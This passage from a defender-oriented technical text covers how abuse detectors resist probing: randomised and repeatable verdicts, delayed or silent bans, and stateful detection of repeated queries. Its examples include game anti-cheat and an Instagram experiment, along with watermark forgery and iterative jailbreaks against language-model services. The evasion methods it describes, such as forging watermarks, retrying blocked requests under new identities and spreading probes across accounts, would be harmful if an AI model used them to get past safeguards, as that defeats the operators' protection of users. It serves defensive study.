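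Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. They tested it on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. As the number of tries grew, this defence became less accurate than a version that used the same noise every time, even when the vote used 100 copies.

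They then tested whether randomness had been protecting these systems by building fixed versions of three defences and attacking them with full knowledge of the models. For smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust once the vote included about five copies. The two versions of the second defence gave nearly identical results. The third, DiffPure, classified 88% of images correctly under attack in its random form, but only 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and three patterns matched the random form.

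Lucas and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid randomness where they can, and should test a fixed version alongside any random one. Their comparison of the three defences may not apply to abuse detectors, whose attackers usually see only verdicts. They acknowledge that randomness can hinder attacks that rely on verdicts alone. The argument about retrying still applies, because it doesn't depend on what the attacker knows.

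Honest people also send the same message more than once. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out that a random classifier will probably reject even a harmless input at least once if someone submits it often enough. Suppose an organiser on the invented service sends one invitation to 100 people, and each copy has a 99% chance of passing. There is a 63% chance that the detector blocks at least one copy.

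### Giving identical probes the same answer

The usual fix is to make the random draw repeatable, for example by storing each answer and reusing it. *bioETH-Beacon* (2026), a system for queries about genetic data, adds a random number from 0 to B − 1 to each count it releases. Anyone who repeats a query and keeps the lowest answer will eventually see the true count. With B = 8, six repeats give a better than even chance of seeing it. The paper therefore recommends combining the noise with query limits or stored answers.

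A secret key, like the fixed seed in *ADS-C*, lets the detector repeat its verdict on a message without storing it. The detector puts the key and the message through a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and scales the result to a number between 0 and 1. The message passes if this number is below the message's pass rate. If a message has a 5% pass rate and its number is 0.62, the detector blocks every copy. The operator should not change the key too often, because each change gives every message a new number and so another chance to pass.

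*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) tested this method on public tools that check text for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks it as the work of a particular language model. Attackers can forge a watermark by changing one word or word fragment at a time and keeping the changes that raise the tool's score. This worked 98% of the time and took about three queries per word or fragment. The researchers then added noise to the score, using a secret key and the text to generate it. The attack's success rate fell to zero, and the tool's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.2%.

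That is a good result for a small loss of accuracy, but the attackers did not adapt their method to the noise. According to the paper, they could change several fragments at once to make the effect stand out, though this would take many more queries. The noise was also less effective against attackers trying to remove a watermark, because nearly random changes can do that.

A repeatable draw also puts errors into an attacker's copy that averaging can't remove. *ADS-C* measured this on a set of images with 100 categories. In one test, the classifier strongly distorted its output for a fixed, randomly chosen tenth of the images, which changed some of its answers. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points, and the accuracy of a copy trained only on its answers fell by about 8.5, from 47.0% to 38.5%. When the classifier distorted more than about half of its outputs, the copy lost less accuracy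 than the original. On another set, with ten categories, the two losses were roughly equal at every setting. According to the paper, an equal loss is no better than deploying a worse model.

### Near-duplicates

If a repeatable draw depends on the exact text of a message, an attacker can get a new number by making a small change, such as adding a space. A spammer who sends 60 trivially different versions of a message, each with a 5% chance of passing, has a 95% chance that at least one gets through. The spammer can also average the verdicts to estimate the pass rate.

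Making the random draw repeatable, so that identical messages always get the same verdict, can make bulk abuse worse. A spammer who sends 10,000 copies of a message at a 5% pass rate gets about 500 through if the detector makes a new draw for each copy. If the draw is repeatable, the spammer can find one version that passes and get all 10,000 copies of it through.

Designers of private databases face the same problem. Diffix, which answers questions about groups of people, adds "sticky" noise that stays the same when someone repeats a query. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) describes attacks that get independent samples of the noise by using differently worded but logically equivalent queries. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) shows how attackers can combine queries about different groups to remove noise from published counts. Attackers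 need more queries when the noise is larger.

A service can resist small edits by basing the random draw on a coarse fingerprint, which stays the same when minor details change. *MemGuard* (2019), a defence against attackers who try to learn whether a person's data helped train a model, rounds each feature before computing the draw. A messaging service could ignore spaces, punctuation and capital letters, or use only a link's destination address. The best inputs are those that attackers find hard to replace, such as the bank account that receives a payment.

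A coarser fingerprint also groups more honest messages together, so one unlucky draw can block all of them. An attacker can still look for changes that move a message into a different group. For example, if the service rounds sending rates down to the nearest 50, a sender who contacts 349 strangers an hour gets a different draw from one who contacts 350.

### Tying the draw to an account

The service can also base the draw on an account instead of the message. The table shows which actions give an attacker a new draw.

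| The draw depends on | Resending unchanged | Rewording slightly | Using another sending account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The exact message | No | Yes | No |
| A coarse fingerprint | No | Sometimes | No |
| The sending account | No | No | Yes |
| The receiving account | No | No | No |

If the pass rate depends only on the score, tying the random draw to an account in effect gives that account its own secret threshold. If the draw is tied to the sender's account, an attacker can open accounts until one has a lenient threshold. If 5% of accounts would let a certain message through, an attacker who opens 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one of them, and can then use it to send similar messages repeatedly.

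Tying the draw to the recipient protects better against targeted attacks. A fraudster who wants to reach one victim can't change the victim's threshold by rewording the request or opening new accounts, and test messages to other inboxes won't reveal it. But this is unfair to recipients, because those with lenient thresholds get more abuse and those with strict ones lose more legitimate mail.

Companies that sell models can use similar defences. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) proposes giving each buyer a slightly different model, so that an evasion developed on one copy may fail on another. A buyer who signs up under several names can weaken this defence by looking for inputs that fool all their copies, but it still works better than distributing identical ones. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) proposes a defence against attacks that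 use several copies.

A spammer with many receiving accounts can also average out the randomness across them, even if each account always gives the same verdict on a given message. Suppose a message reaches all 60 of the spammer's test inboxes. If its pass rate across recipients were 95% or lower, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the spammer can be fairly confident that the message will reach nearly everyone.

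*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language-model services whose users can retry blocked requests under new identities. Retrying removes the defence's advantage unless the service has independent evidence linking the identities or each attempt has a real cost. The service cannot identify attackers from retries alone, because honest users also try again after being wrongly blocked.

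### When randomising is worth trying

Randomising is most promising when attackers can't cheaply repeat or vary an attempt. An input with pass rate p takes 1/p tries on average to get through, so retrying pays whenever the value of success exceeds the cost of 1/p attempts. If a fraudulent payment is worth $1,000 and has a 5% pass rate, the fraudster profits on average if each attempt costs less than $50. Much of the cost of an attempt may come from replacing a banned account.

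The operator should also avoid randomising verdicts in clear cases. If the detector is almost certain that a message is abusive, even a 1% chance of passing means a persistent attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Randomising does less harm when the detector is uncertain, since some of those messages would get through anyway, provided that the extra errors are tolerable for honest senders.

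The random draw should be repeatable and depend on something attackers can't easily change. Before adopting randomisation, the operator should test it against attackers who resend, reword and switch accounts, and compare it with the best fixed detector under the same attacks. If the fixed detector performs as well, there is no reason to randomise.

On the invented service, these conditions again favour randomising for payment requests but not for advertising. A fraudster can't easily replace the account that will receive the money, and may lose it after one blocked request. A spammer, however, can keep rewording an advertisement and is content to reach only the recipients with lenient thresholds.

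## Delaying or hiding the response

An attacker who resends a message to average out the randomness in the verdicts needs to see the results quickly. An operator can slow the attacker down by acting on abuse but revealing the action later or never. Bursztein recommends delaying feedback as long as possible, and several large services do so. It is hard to delay what the attacker learns without also delaying protection for everyone else.

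### The attack cycle

Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, describe how Facebook fought abuse when it was checking 25 billion user actions a day. They divide the contest with an attacker into four phases:

1. *Attack:* the attack is under way and Facebook has not noticed it.
2. *Detect:* Facebook has noticed the attack and is preparing a response, for example by training a model.
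3. *Defence:* the response works, but the attacker has not yet realised this.
4. *Mutate:* the attacker has realised and is changing the attack to get round the response. If this succeeds, the cycle starts again.

Facebook tries to make attacks unprofitable by shortening the attack and detect phases, when attackers do their damage, and lengthening the defence and mutate phases. Better detection shortens the attack phase, and building and deploying models faster shortens the detect phase. Hiding the response lengthens the defence phase, and relying on features that are hard for attackers to change lengthens the mutate phase.

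Phishers once used stolen Facebook accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of the owners' friends. When Facebook filtered these, the phishers added punctuation, HTML tags and images to disguise the text. Facebook then began checking IP addresses, users' spam reports and signs of disguised text, so the phishers had to send their messages through proxies and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Facebook eventually stopped this attack, but similar ones continued.

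### Late detection and late disclosure

With delayed disclosure, the service stops the abuse immediately but the attacker finds out later. This avoids the added harm of delayed detection, which lets the abuse continue for longer.

Stein and colleagues illustrate the harm of late detection with a phishing attack that began from a small set of accounts. Some people who followed the links gave away their passwords, and the attacker used their accounts to send more messages. The attack grew exponentially within a couple of hours. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour and responded immediately, and the volume fell as the attacker lost the stolen accounts. If such an attack doubles every two hours, waiting another four hours quadruples the number of messages sent per hour.

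This is why Stein and colleagues prefer a quick, rough response to a slower, more accurate one. They compare a 2% false-positive rate on an attack that affects 1,000 users with a 1% rate a day later, when the attack affects 100,000. If the rates apply to the affected users, the early response wrongly flags 20 people and the later one 1,000.

Most methods of delaying or hiding a response fall somewhere between late detection and pure late disclosure:

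| Response | What happens to the abuse | When the attacker can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Open block | It fails | At once |
| Postponed ban | It continues until the ban | When the ban arrives |
| Batch of bans | It continues until the next batch | When the batch goes out |
| Later removal | It takes effect, then disappears | On checking again later |
| Message hidden from its targets | It never arrives | On checking from another account, or when nobody responds |

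### Postponed and batched bans

Riot Games, which makes the online games VALORANT and League of Legends, often detects a cheater immediately with its anti-cheat software, Vanguard, but waits before banning the account. Chavez explains in *Vanguard x VALORANT* that if bans were immediate, a cheat developer could change the cheat, open a new account, see whether Riot banned it, and repeat until they knew what Vanguard was detecting. Delaying bans slows this process and keeps each detection method useful for longer.

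The delays are fairly short. In *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record*, published in January 2025, Koskinas reported that the median VALORANT cheater in the previous year had completed six games before being banned. He also mentions a monthly wave of bans against users of expensive cheating hardware. In 2024, writing as mirageofpenguins in */dev*, he reported that the number of games League of Legends cheaters completed before a ban had fallen from more than 45 to fewer than ten. Most of the remaining delay was deliberate. He described a trade-off in which banning people faster makes cheat developers update sooner, and Riot then takes longer to detect the new versions.

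Riot also tries to hide the reason for each ban. In an earlier */dev* post, mirageofpenguins explained that traps hidden in the game usually work only once, because cheaters examine the resulting bans and soon find the trap. Banning in batches can make the trap harder to find by mixing bans from several detection methods.

Valve, which runs the Steam game store, has used similar methods. Its president, Gabe Newell, described one in a 2014 statement, reported in the Tom's Hardware article *Valve Says Its Anti-cheat System Doesn't Spy on Users*. Valve's anti-cheat software, VAC, checked for signs that a player's computer had contacted the servers that cheat sellers used to verify payment. It marked matching players for a future ban, and Valve banned 570 of them. The check worked for 13 days before cheat sellers found a way round it. They may have done this without seeing any bans, because part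 of the check ran on players' computers, where they could study it.

Other developers can use a setting in Valve's ban interface to delay a ban according to Valve's default rules. On its support page, Valve says it will not tell banned players which cheat it detected, because this would only help cheat developers. However, Valve's *Anti-cheat and Game Bans* advises developers to explain clearly to banned players why they can't play. The policy is therefore to tell players that they are banned, but to do so late and keep the technical cause secret.

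Outsiders cannot tell from a sudden wave of bans alone whether a company has been saving them up. TechSpot reported that Valve's anti-cheat system, VAC, banned more than 28,500 accounts on one Wednesday and 61,423 the next day, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 on most days. It said the likely explanation was that Valve had identified a new cheat and banned everyone who used it.

Delaying bans also means the operator learns of its mistakes later. Suppose a faulty rule on the invented messaging service flags 50 honest accounts a day. If the service bans accounts daily, complaints could expose the fault after the first 50, but if it bans them in monthly batches, it could ban 1,500 honest people before any of them complains. In January 2026, PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* described a wave whose targets included a co-creator of a newly added map. It was unclear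 whether the bans were mistaken, but Valve had reversed some bans the month before. An operator that postpones bans should use the time to have people review a sample of the flagged accounts.

Postponing a ban also makes each account more valuable to its owner. Stein and colleagues point out that a fake account's value depends on what it does over its whole lifetime, so catching it early reduces what an attacker can afford to invest. If a spammer pays $2 for an account that sends 100 messages a day, each message costs 2 cents if the account is banned after one day, but only about 0.07 cents if it is banned after 30.

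### Hiding messages from their targets

A service that controls delivery can avoid most of this harm through silent enforcement, which means acting against an input or account without revealing the action to its owner. Facebook let a suspected phisher see their own messages as usual but hid them from everyone else. Stein and colleagues call this subverting "attack canaries", the signs an attacker watches to check whether an attack still works. The phisher keeps sending messages that can't hurt anyone and has no immediate reason to change them.

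Sending a message to the spam folder is a milder way to hide the response. One example of a Facebook rule sends a message to the recipient's spam folder if it contains a link and scores above set thresholds on two detectors, one for fake accounts and one for bad links. The sender may not notice, but a recipient who expected the message can still find it.

Silent enforcement can't always last. Many phishing messages come from stolen accounts, and Facebook has to return those accounts to their owners and lock the attacker out, which reveals that it has detected the attack. Silence may still protect people until then. Silent enforcement also affects honest senders whom the detector flags by mistake, which raises questions of fairness and law.

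### An experiment on Instagram

*Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) measured how attackers responded to open and delayed enforcement. The attackers were businesses that offered to make Instagram users look more popular. Customers handed over their passwords, and the businesses used their accounts to follow other people or like their photos. Boostgram and two related services, Instalex and Instazood, followed strangers in the hope that some would follow back. Hublaagram made its customers' accounts follow and like one another.

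For six weeks in 2017, the researchers divided Instagram accounts into ten equal groups and applied a different treatment to each of three:

- In one group, Instagram blocked follows above a daily limit as they happened.
- In another, it let these follows through but removed them a day later.
- In a control group, it did nothing.

They set a separate limit for each network the businesses used. Where honest people also used the network, the limit was high enough that 99% of their accounts stayed below it on a typical day.

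The businesses responded to blocking but not to delayed removal. Boostgram immediately cut the blocked accounts' activity to just below the limit and kept testing the limit. The researchers thought these reactions were probably automatic, and they found public code for one of the services, which could detect blocks. They then extended the experiment to 90% of accounts, removing follows a day late for one week and blocking them the next. Boostgram again reacted only to the blocking.

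For several more months, Instagram kept blocking likes and removing follows a day after they were made. All the businesses eventually moved their likes to other networks, where the block didn't apply, and one used a large set of proxies. But Instalex and Instazood eventually moved their follows back to the original network, where Instagram was still removing them.

This is good evidence that delay can prevent adaptation, because the six-week experiment compared the two responses on the same kind of action at the same time. But the businesses may have ignored the removals partly because they lost little. A stranger who received a follow had a day to follow back, and in the researchers' tests 10% to 16% did. Removing the original follow would not by itself undo the follow-back. Boostgram, Instalex and Instazood also offered to unfollow people automatically, so some customers wanted the original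 follows removed anyway.

Hublaagram's customers lost followers they had asked for, but Hublaagram charged for likes and not follows, so it had little income at stake. When Instagram blocked likes, Hublaagram adapted after about three weeks. Instagram could not test delayed removal on likes. DeKoven and colleagues conclude that a response lasts longest when it doesn't visibly damage the abuser's business. An operator should therefore check whether a quiet response removes the benefit of the abuse or only its visible traces.

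Open responses can also succeed if they target something that attackers struggle to replace. *Measuring and Mitigating OAuth Access Token Abuse by Collusion Networks* describes services that sold likes on Facebook. These services quickly adapted to new limits on activity, but Facebook stopped them by cancelling the access tokens they had collected and blocking the networks they used.

### Probing with many accounts at once

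Delay works best when the attacker needs the result of one probe to choose the next. In the earlier example, an attacker who knew that the invented service's limit on messages to strangers was between 1 and 1,024 could find it with ten probes. If each verdict takes a day to appear, the search takes ten days instead of a few hours.

An attacker with more accounts can test several values on the same day. With k accounts, each round divides the remaining range into k + 1 parts, so the number of rounds needed to find one of N values is

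log N / log(k + 1), rounded up

With 31 accounts, the attacker first has each one write to a different number of strangers, using 33, 65, 97 and so on up to 993. If the limit is 300, the accounts that write to 289 or fewer pass and the rest are flagged. The limit must then be one of the 32 values from 289 to 320, and another 31 probes are enough to find it.

| Accounts used at once | Days, with a one-day delay | Total probes | Flagged probes, if the limit is 300 |
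|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 42 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 724 |

A longer delay lengthens each round but doesn't change the number of rounds. If the service discloses its verdicts in monthly batches, an attacker with one account needs ten months and an attacker with 31 accounts needs two.

The faster search gets more probes flagged. If the attacker loses a $2 account for each flagged probe, the ten-day search costs $10 and the two-day search costs $84. Even the higher price may be small for a spammer who can use the result on thousands of accounts. Delay is therefore much more effective when accounts are expensive or the operator can recognise that the 31 accounts belong together.

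Delay also makes changing detectors on a schedule more effective. If the service moves the limit every week, the attacker with one account never finishes the search in time, but the attacker with 31 accounts still does.

Batches are also less confusing to attackers who plan their tests. Suppose a spammer thinks that exactly one of seven habits is causing bans. Three accounts are enough to identify it in a single batch:

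| Account | Habits it uses |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

If Valve-style batching removed only A and C, for instance, the cause would have to be habit 5, the only one used on both accounts but not on B. In practice, detectors combine several features and don't catch every offender, so the spammer would need more accounts. But a long delay does not by itself hide which behaviour led to a ban.

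Some attacks need little more than one round of probing. The spammer with forty versions of an advertisement can send them all on the same day and wait to see which pass. Sethi and Kantardzic's simulated attacker needed fewer than 50 random tries on average to find its first successful input, and could have sent them all at once. It would have needed further rounds to explore outwards from that input, so delaying the response would have slowed the later stages more.

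### How attackers notice silent enforcement

A phisher can use dummy receiving accounts to detect that messages are being hidden, just as they can use them to learn other verdicts. The service could show the phisher's messages to accounts it has linked to the phisher, but the phisher would still be able to discover the deception through any account the service has failed to link.

Attackers can also use a campaign's results to infer that their messages are being hidden. A phisher can count visits to a fake login page, and a spammer can count sales. Suppose 1% of delivered messages normally lead to a click. If the service hides every message, the phisher gets no clicks. The chance of getting no clicks from 300 delivered messages is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the phisher would have reason to be suspicious after sending 300. A spammer who normally makes one sale per 10,000 messages would have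 to send about 30,000 without a sale to be equally suspicious. Silent enforcement therefore takes longer to detect in campaigns that rarely succeed.

The operator could let half the messages through to make the change less obvious. The phisher would then need about 3,100 messages to distinguish a 1% click rate from 0.5%, according to the formula given earlier for telling two pass rates apart. But about 1,550 phishing messages would reach people and around 16 would lead to clicks, which is a lot of harm to accept for deceiving the phisher longer.

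Attackers who know roughly how long a delay lasts can also plan around it. Koskinas describes cheaters who expect a ban after a few games and so cheat as blatantly as possible until it comes, which Riot calls "ragehacking".

### When the answer can't wait

Some services have to respond immediately. Stein and colleagues give three reasons why many of Facebook's checks had to finish while the user was waiting, usually within 50 milliseconds. Chat happens in real time, a warning about an unwanted friend request makes most sense when the person is sending the request, and some abusive actions would overload other systems if they went through. A shop that accepts card payments also needs a quick answer so that it knows whether to release the goods.

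Valve also sometimes responds immediately. According to Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*, *Counter-Strike 2* automatically cancels a match when the system detects a cheater during play. This protects the other players, but the cheater can tell that something has gone wrong.

Email gives operators more time, because people don't expect an instant reply. A short wait before delivery can improve detection without revealing anything, if every message waits equally long. At Facebook, simple counts updated within 15 milliseconds, but more complex information about links and IP addresses took 5 to 10 seconds. A mail service with similar systems could hold all messages for ten seconds and use both. Bursztein also advises operators to have a way to delay or halt processing in an emergency, while they repair a failed detector.

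Checking links again when people see or click them can limit the harm from late detection. In *Protecting the Graph*, Stein (2011) describes how Facebook sent clicks through an intermediate page so that it could warn users about links it hadn't classified as bad until after they were posted. This protects people who haven't yet clicked, but an attacker can click the link too and see the warning.

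### Weighing the harm done while a ban waits

In games, the delay harms people whom the company could have protected. VALORANT has ten players in a match, so a cheater who completes six games can spoil them for up to 54 other people. Chavez acknowledges this harm, and Koskinas announced a feature that would restore the ranking points players had lost to a cheater after Riot banned the account, though not the time they spent on an unfair game. Payment services have less scope to delay their response, because a fraud victim may not be able to recover the money.

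A simple calculation can help an operator decide whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a detection method lasts T days before attackers get round it, and the operator then needs R days to build a new one. If a abusive messages reach users each day while the method works and b reach them while it doesn't, the daily average is

(T × a + R × b) / (T + R)

The table uses invented numbers for one spam campaign, with R set to 10 days and b to 1,000 messages.

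| Response | Abuse per day while it works (a) | Days it lasts (T) | Average abuse per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block openly | 100 | 10 | 550 |
| Ban after a short wait | 300 | 60 | 400 |
| Ban after a long wait | 600 | 80 | 644 |
| Hide messages from their targets | 100 | 60 | 229 |

The short wait is better than open blocking because the detection method lasts six times as long. The long wait is worse, even if attackers never adapt, because it lets through 600 messages a day from the start. Hiding the messages works best because it makes the detection method last longer without letting more abuse through, but this assumes the spammer doesn't check a receiving account. If the spammer does check, and T falls back to 10 days, hiding is no better than open blocking.

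Operators can measure a directly, but T is harder to estimate. Chavez and Koskinas give no figures for how much longer Riot's detection methods last because of the delays. To find out, an operator can follow the Instagram experiment by applying open and delayed responses to separate groups of accounts, keeping a control group, and watching how soon the abuse changes in each. An abuse seller's known customers should be kept in separate groups where possible, since a seller who learns from an open block in one group can change their behaviour in all of them.

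## Limiting and detecting probing across accounts

A delayed verdict barely slows an attacker who can probe from 31 accounts at once. Similarly, hiding scores and randomising verdicts force an attacker to send more probes but don't stop one who can send enough. The value of withholding information therefore depends on how hard it is to send many probes.

### What a search costs the attacker

A spammer can send a message for almost nothing. The main expense is accounts, because a service closes accounts that send abuse and limits how much any one account can send. The cost of a search is roughly

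P × (F × a + U / m)

where P is the price of an account, F is the number of flagged probes, a is the number of accounts lost per flagged probe, U is the number of unflagged probes, and m is the number of unflagged probes one account can send.

Suppose the invented service closes an account after ten flagged messages (a = 0.1), each account can send 1,000 unflagged messages, and a new account costs $2. In Lowd and Meek's experiment with naive Bayes, the attacker needed 3,083 probes to find a useful list of words and 61,982 to find the most effective ones. If the filter flagged half of these probes, the shorter search would cost about $311 and the longer one about $6,260. Many spammers would not pay nearly $6,000 more for the longer search, which only about halved the number of added words.

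The formula somewhat overstates how many accounts an attacker needs, because the same account can send both kinds of probe. It also uses a fixed allowance, but many limits reset each day, so a patient attacker can reuse the same accounts.

### Flagged and unflagged probes

Researchers usually judge an attack by its total number of probes. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that this is misleading for security systems, because a flagged probe can lose the attacker an account while an unflagged one does the attacker little harm. In the existing attacks they measured, image classifiers flagged at least half of the probes. Their redesigned versions of several attacks reduced the number of flagged probes by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3.

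The saving comes from searching more cautiously. In the earlier example, an attacker found the limit of 300 strangers an hour by halving the range. The attacker could instead start low and go up by one until the first refusal, or go up in steps of 32 and then search the last step one by one. Suppose each flagged probe costs a $2 account and each account can make 25 unflagged ones:

| Search | Probes | Flagged | Cost |
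|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the range | 10 | 5 | $10.40 |
| Steps of 32, then steps of 1 | 22 | 2 | $5.60 |
| Steps of 1 | 300 | 1 | $25.92 |

The most cautious search gets only one probe flagged, but it needs so many unflagged ones that it sends the most probes overall. Some of the redesigned attacks have the same drawback. The one that achieved the 7.3-fold reduction sent about 350 times as many unflagged probes as the original attack.

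Against a commercial detector of explicit images, another, more cautious attack needed 311 probes, of which 79 were flagged, while the original needed 225, of which 172 were flagged. In 2023 Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations. If each account could be used until seven probes were flagged, the cautious attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) reply in *Rewriting the Budget* that unflagged probes cost money too. They consider an attack on X with 100 flagged probes and a million unflagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the flagged probes use up 10 accounts. But X also limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, so an attacker who opens a new account on reaching that limit needs about 400 accounts for the unflagged probes. Salmani and colleagues designed attacks that balance the two costs,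 and these improved on earlier methods by up to 40% in some settings.

The attacker needs the 400 accounts only to finish quickly. With ten accounts, the attacker could send the million posts in about six weeks, provided the detector did not change in the meantime. Daily limits therefore work better when the operator also retrains the detector often.

An operator needs to both punish flagged messages and limit total volume. If the service only punishes flagged messages, attackers can switch to cautious searches, and if it only limits volume, they can search quickly and ignore the flags. The exact savings for images may not carry over to messages, because an attacker can adjust an image in much finer steps than a sentence.

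### Recognising probes from one account

A login page locks an account after several wrong passwords, without needing to know the person's intent. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that services should watch for probing in the same way. An attacker who is refining an input usually sends many slightly different versions of it in quick succession. A detector that stores past inputs can find this pattern by comparing each new input with them, which is impossible if it judges each input separately.

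*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a system that keeps a separate history of each account's images. For each new image, the system finds the 50 most similar images in that history and calculates their average distance from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the system closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that ordinary images cause false alarms 0.1% of the time.

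One standard attack took an average of 14,720 probes to produce one successful image, and the system detected it 288 times during those probes. The attacker would therefore have needed about 288 accounts. The researchers then adapted several attacks to the defence. The most effective still needed 97 accounts for each success, or $194 at $2 per account.

The standard attack made about 51 probes from each account, because the system can't raise an alarm until it has 50 earlier images to compare. An attacker who knows this can switch accounts just before the alarm, without losing any accounts. Keeping the history for longer doesn't solve the problem. If it lasts 100 hours, an attacker with one account who waits for it to expire before each detection needs more than a year, but an attacker with a hundred accounts doesn't have to wait.

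### Comparing probes across accounts

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, avoid this weakness by comparing each input with recent inputs from every account. Their system makes a fingerprint of each image in four steps:

1. Round the pixel values, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Divide the image into many short, overlapping runs of pixels.
3. Combine each run with a secret value and convert it into a number that outsiders can't predict.
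4. Keep 50 of these numbers, chosen by a fixed rule.

If more than 25 of the 50 numbers match those of an earlier image, the system treats both images as probes. Engineers had already used similar text fingerprints to find copied program code and spam.

Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image classifiers. Blacklight detected every attack, usually after two to seven probes. The hardest attack to detect took between 19 and 48 probes on average. When Blacklight rejected the probes it recognised, no attack succeeded within 100,000 tries. Against the 2019 system, attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time, depending on the attack.

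Extra accounts also don't shorten an attacker's wait for Blacklight's memory to expire, because all accounts share that memory. With a daily reset, an attacker who stopped after each rejection and resumed the next day would have needed about three years to complete the fastest attack.

### False alarms on honest repetition

Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. Eykholt and colleagues ran it on 10,000 small photographs, 117,577 pictures of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands, and found no false matches. But these collections contain few near-duplicates, while users of many real services send them routinely, for example by forwarding jokes or invitations.

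Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested this problem with still images from a fixed camera, which all look much alike, and proposed a way to tell them from probes. An attacker chooses each probe in response to earlier answers, so the classifier's confidence tends to shift gradually over the series. With camera images, Lee and colleagues expect the confidence to vary without depending on earlier answers. Their system collects at least 15 similar inputs, then runs a standard statistical test for such dependence. An operator can use this method even if the service hides its scores from users.

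The table shows how many sequences each system flagged out of 100, with 50 images in each sequence.

| System | Attacks, small images | Attacks, large images | Camera images, small | Camera images, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 53 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues' system | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning Blacklight removed its false alarms but made it miss about half of the attacks. In the same test, the new system raised few false alarms and missed few attacks. In a harder test that mixed attacks with thousands of harmless images, the researchers reported an average false-positive rate of 6% for the large images, although they define that rate loosely.

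Even a rate of 0.1% would affect 990 of the invented service's 990,000 honest messages each day. The new test may also fail to clear an honest person who keeps rewording a blocked message until it gets through, because each version depends on the previous answer, as an attacker's does.

### Attacks that memory does not stop

Attackers can adapt to these systems. Lee and colleagues cite 2023 research that found attackers could evade similarity-based detectors. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, November 2026) found that grouping similar requests to a language model stopped most standard iterative attacks, but that adapted attacks still succeeded. Eykholt and colleagues argue that detection is useful even when it doesn't stop an attack, because it slows the attacker down and gives the operator time to respond.

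Remembering past queries also helps much less against indiscriminate attacks. Chen, Carlini and Wagner point out that their image classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker who would accept any misclassified image could expect to find one after about 13 unrelated tries. A spammer with forty differently worded advertisements can test them all without sending two that look alike.

Attackers who want to copy a detector can also vary their probes, but operators can look for this. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), one defence forced attackers to create as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model. At $2 each, those accounts would cost only $130.

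### Rate limits, sign-up costs and linked accounts

Since memory can't catch every series of probes, the operator also needs to make accounts harder to use for probing and harder to replace. Rate limits reduce m, the number of unflagged probes an account can send. They do the least harm to honest people if they are strict for new accounts and relax as accounts age. They should not depend on the detector's score, because they would reveal it.

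Raising the price of an account increases the cost of every kind of probe. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest requiring a valid payment card or phone number, or charging a fee. If an evasion is worth $500 to an attacker and uses up 97 accounts, it stops being profitable once accounts cost more than about $5.15. But an attacker may be able to buy or steal existing accounts for less than new ones cost. Some honest people also have no payment card or don't want to give a phone number. A service can reduce this problem by letting anyone join and asking for a number only when someone tries to message many strangers.

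Linking accounts that probably belong to the same person makes it harder to spread probes among them. If linked accounts share one allowance, an attacker can't send more by opening more of them. The service can also close the whole group when one member sends too much abuse. In the earlier example, the attacker loses one account for every ten flagged messages. If the attacker loses a group of 20 instead, *a* rises from 0.1 to 2, and the price of the shorter word search rises from $311 to about $6,170.

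An operator that links accounts by mistake can punish people for what someone else did. Everyone at a school may share an IP address, and a family may share a computer. Similar messages are also weak evidence, because honest people forward messages to one another. An operator might apply shared limits when the evidence is weak, and close a group of accounts only when several independent signs, such as a shared payment card and a shared device, connect them.

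### Banning a prober or continuing to watch

Li and colleagues considered three ways to respond to a recognised probe. Closing the account is simple, but it heavily penalises an honest user who is wrongly flagged, and an attacker can continue from another account. Giving misleading answers might help identify the attacker, but it takes more computing, and the service must avoid giving useful answers by mistake. They preferred to reject the probe and leave the account open, which works only if the service recognises most probes.

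Rejection works better if the service uses the same general code for every refusal. The attacker then can't tell whether the detector classified the message as abusive or the service recognised a probe, and may draw the wrong conclusion. But an honest sender who corrects a wrongly blocked message may be refused again, so the service needs another way to help them.

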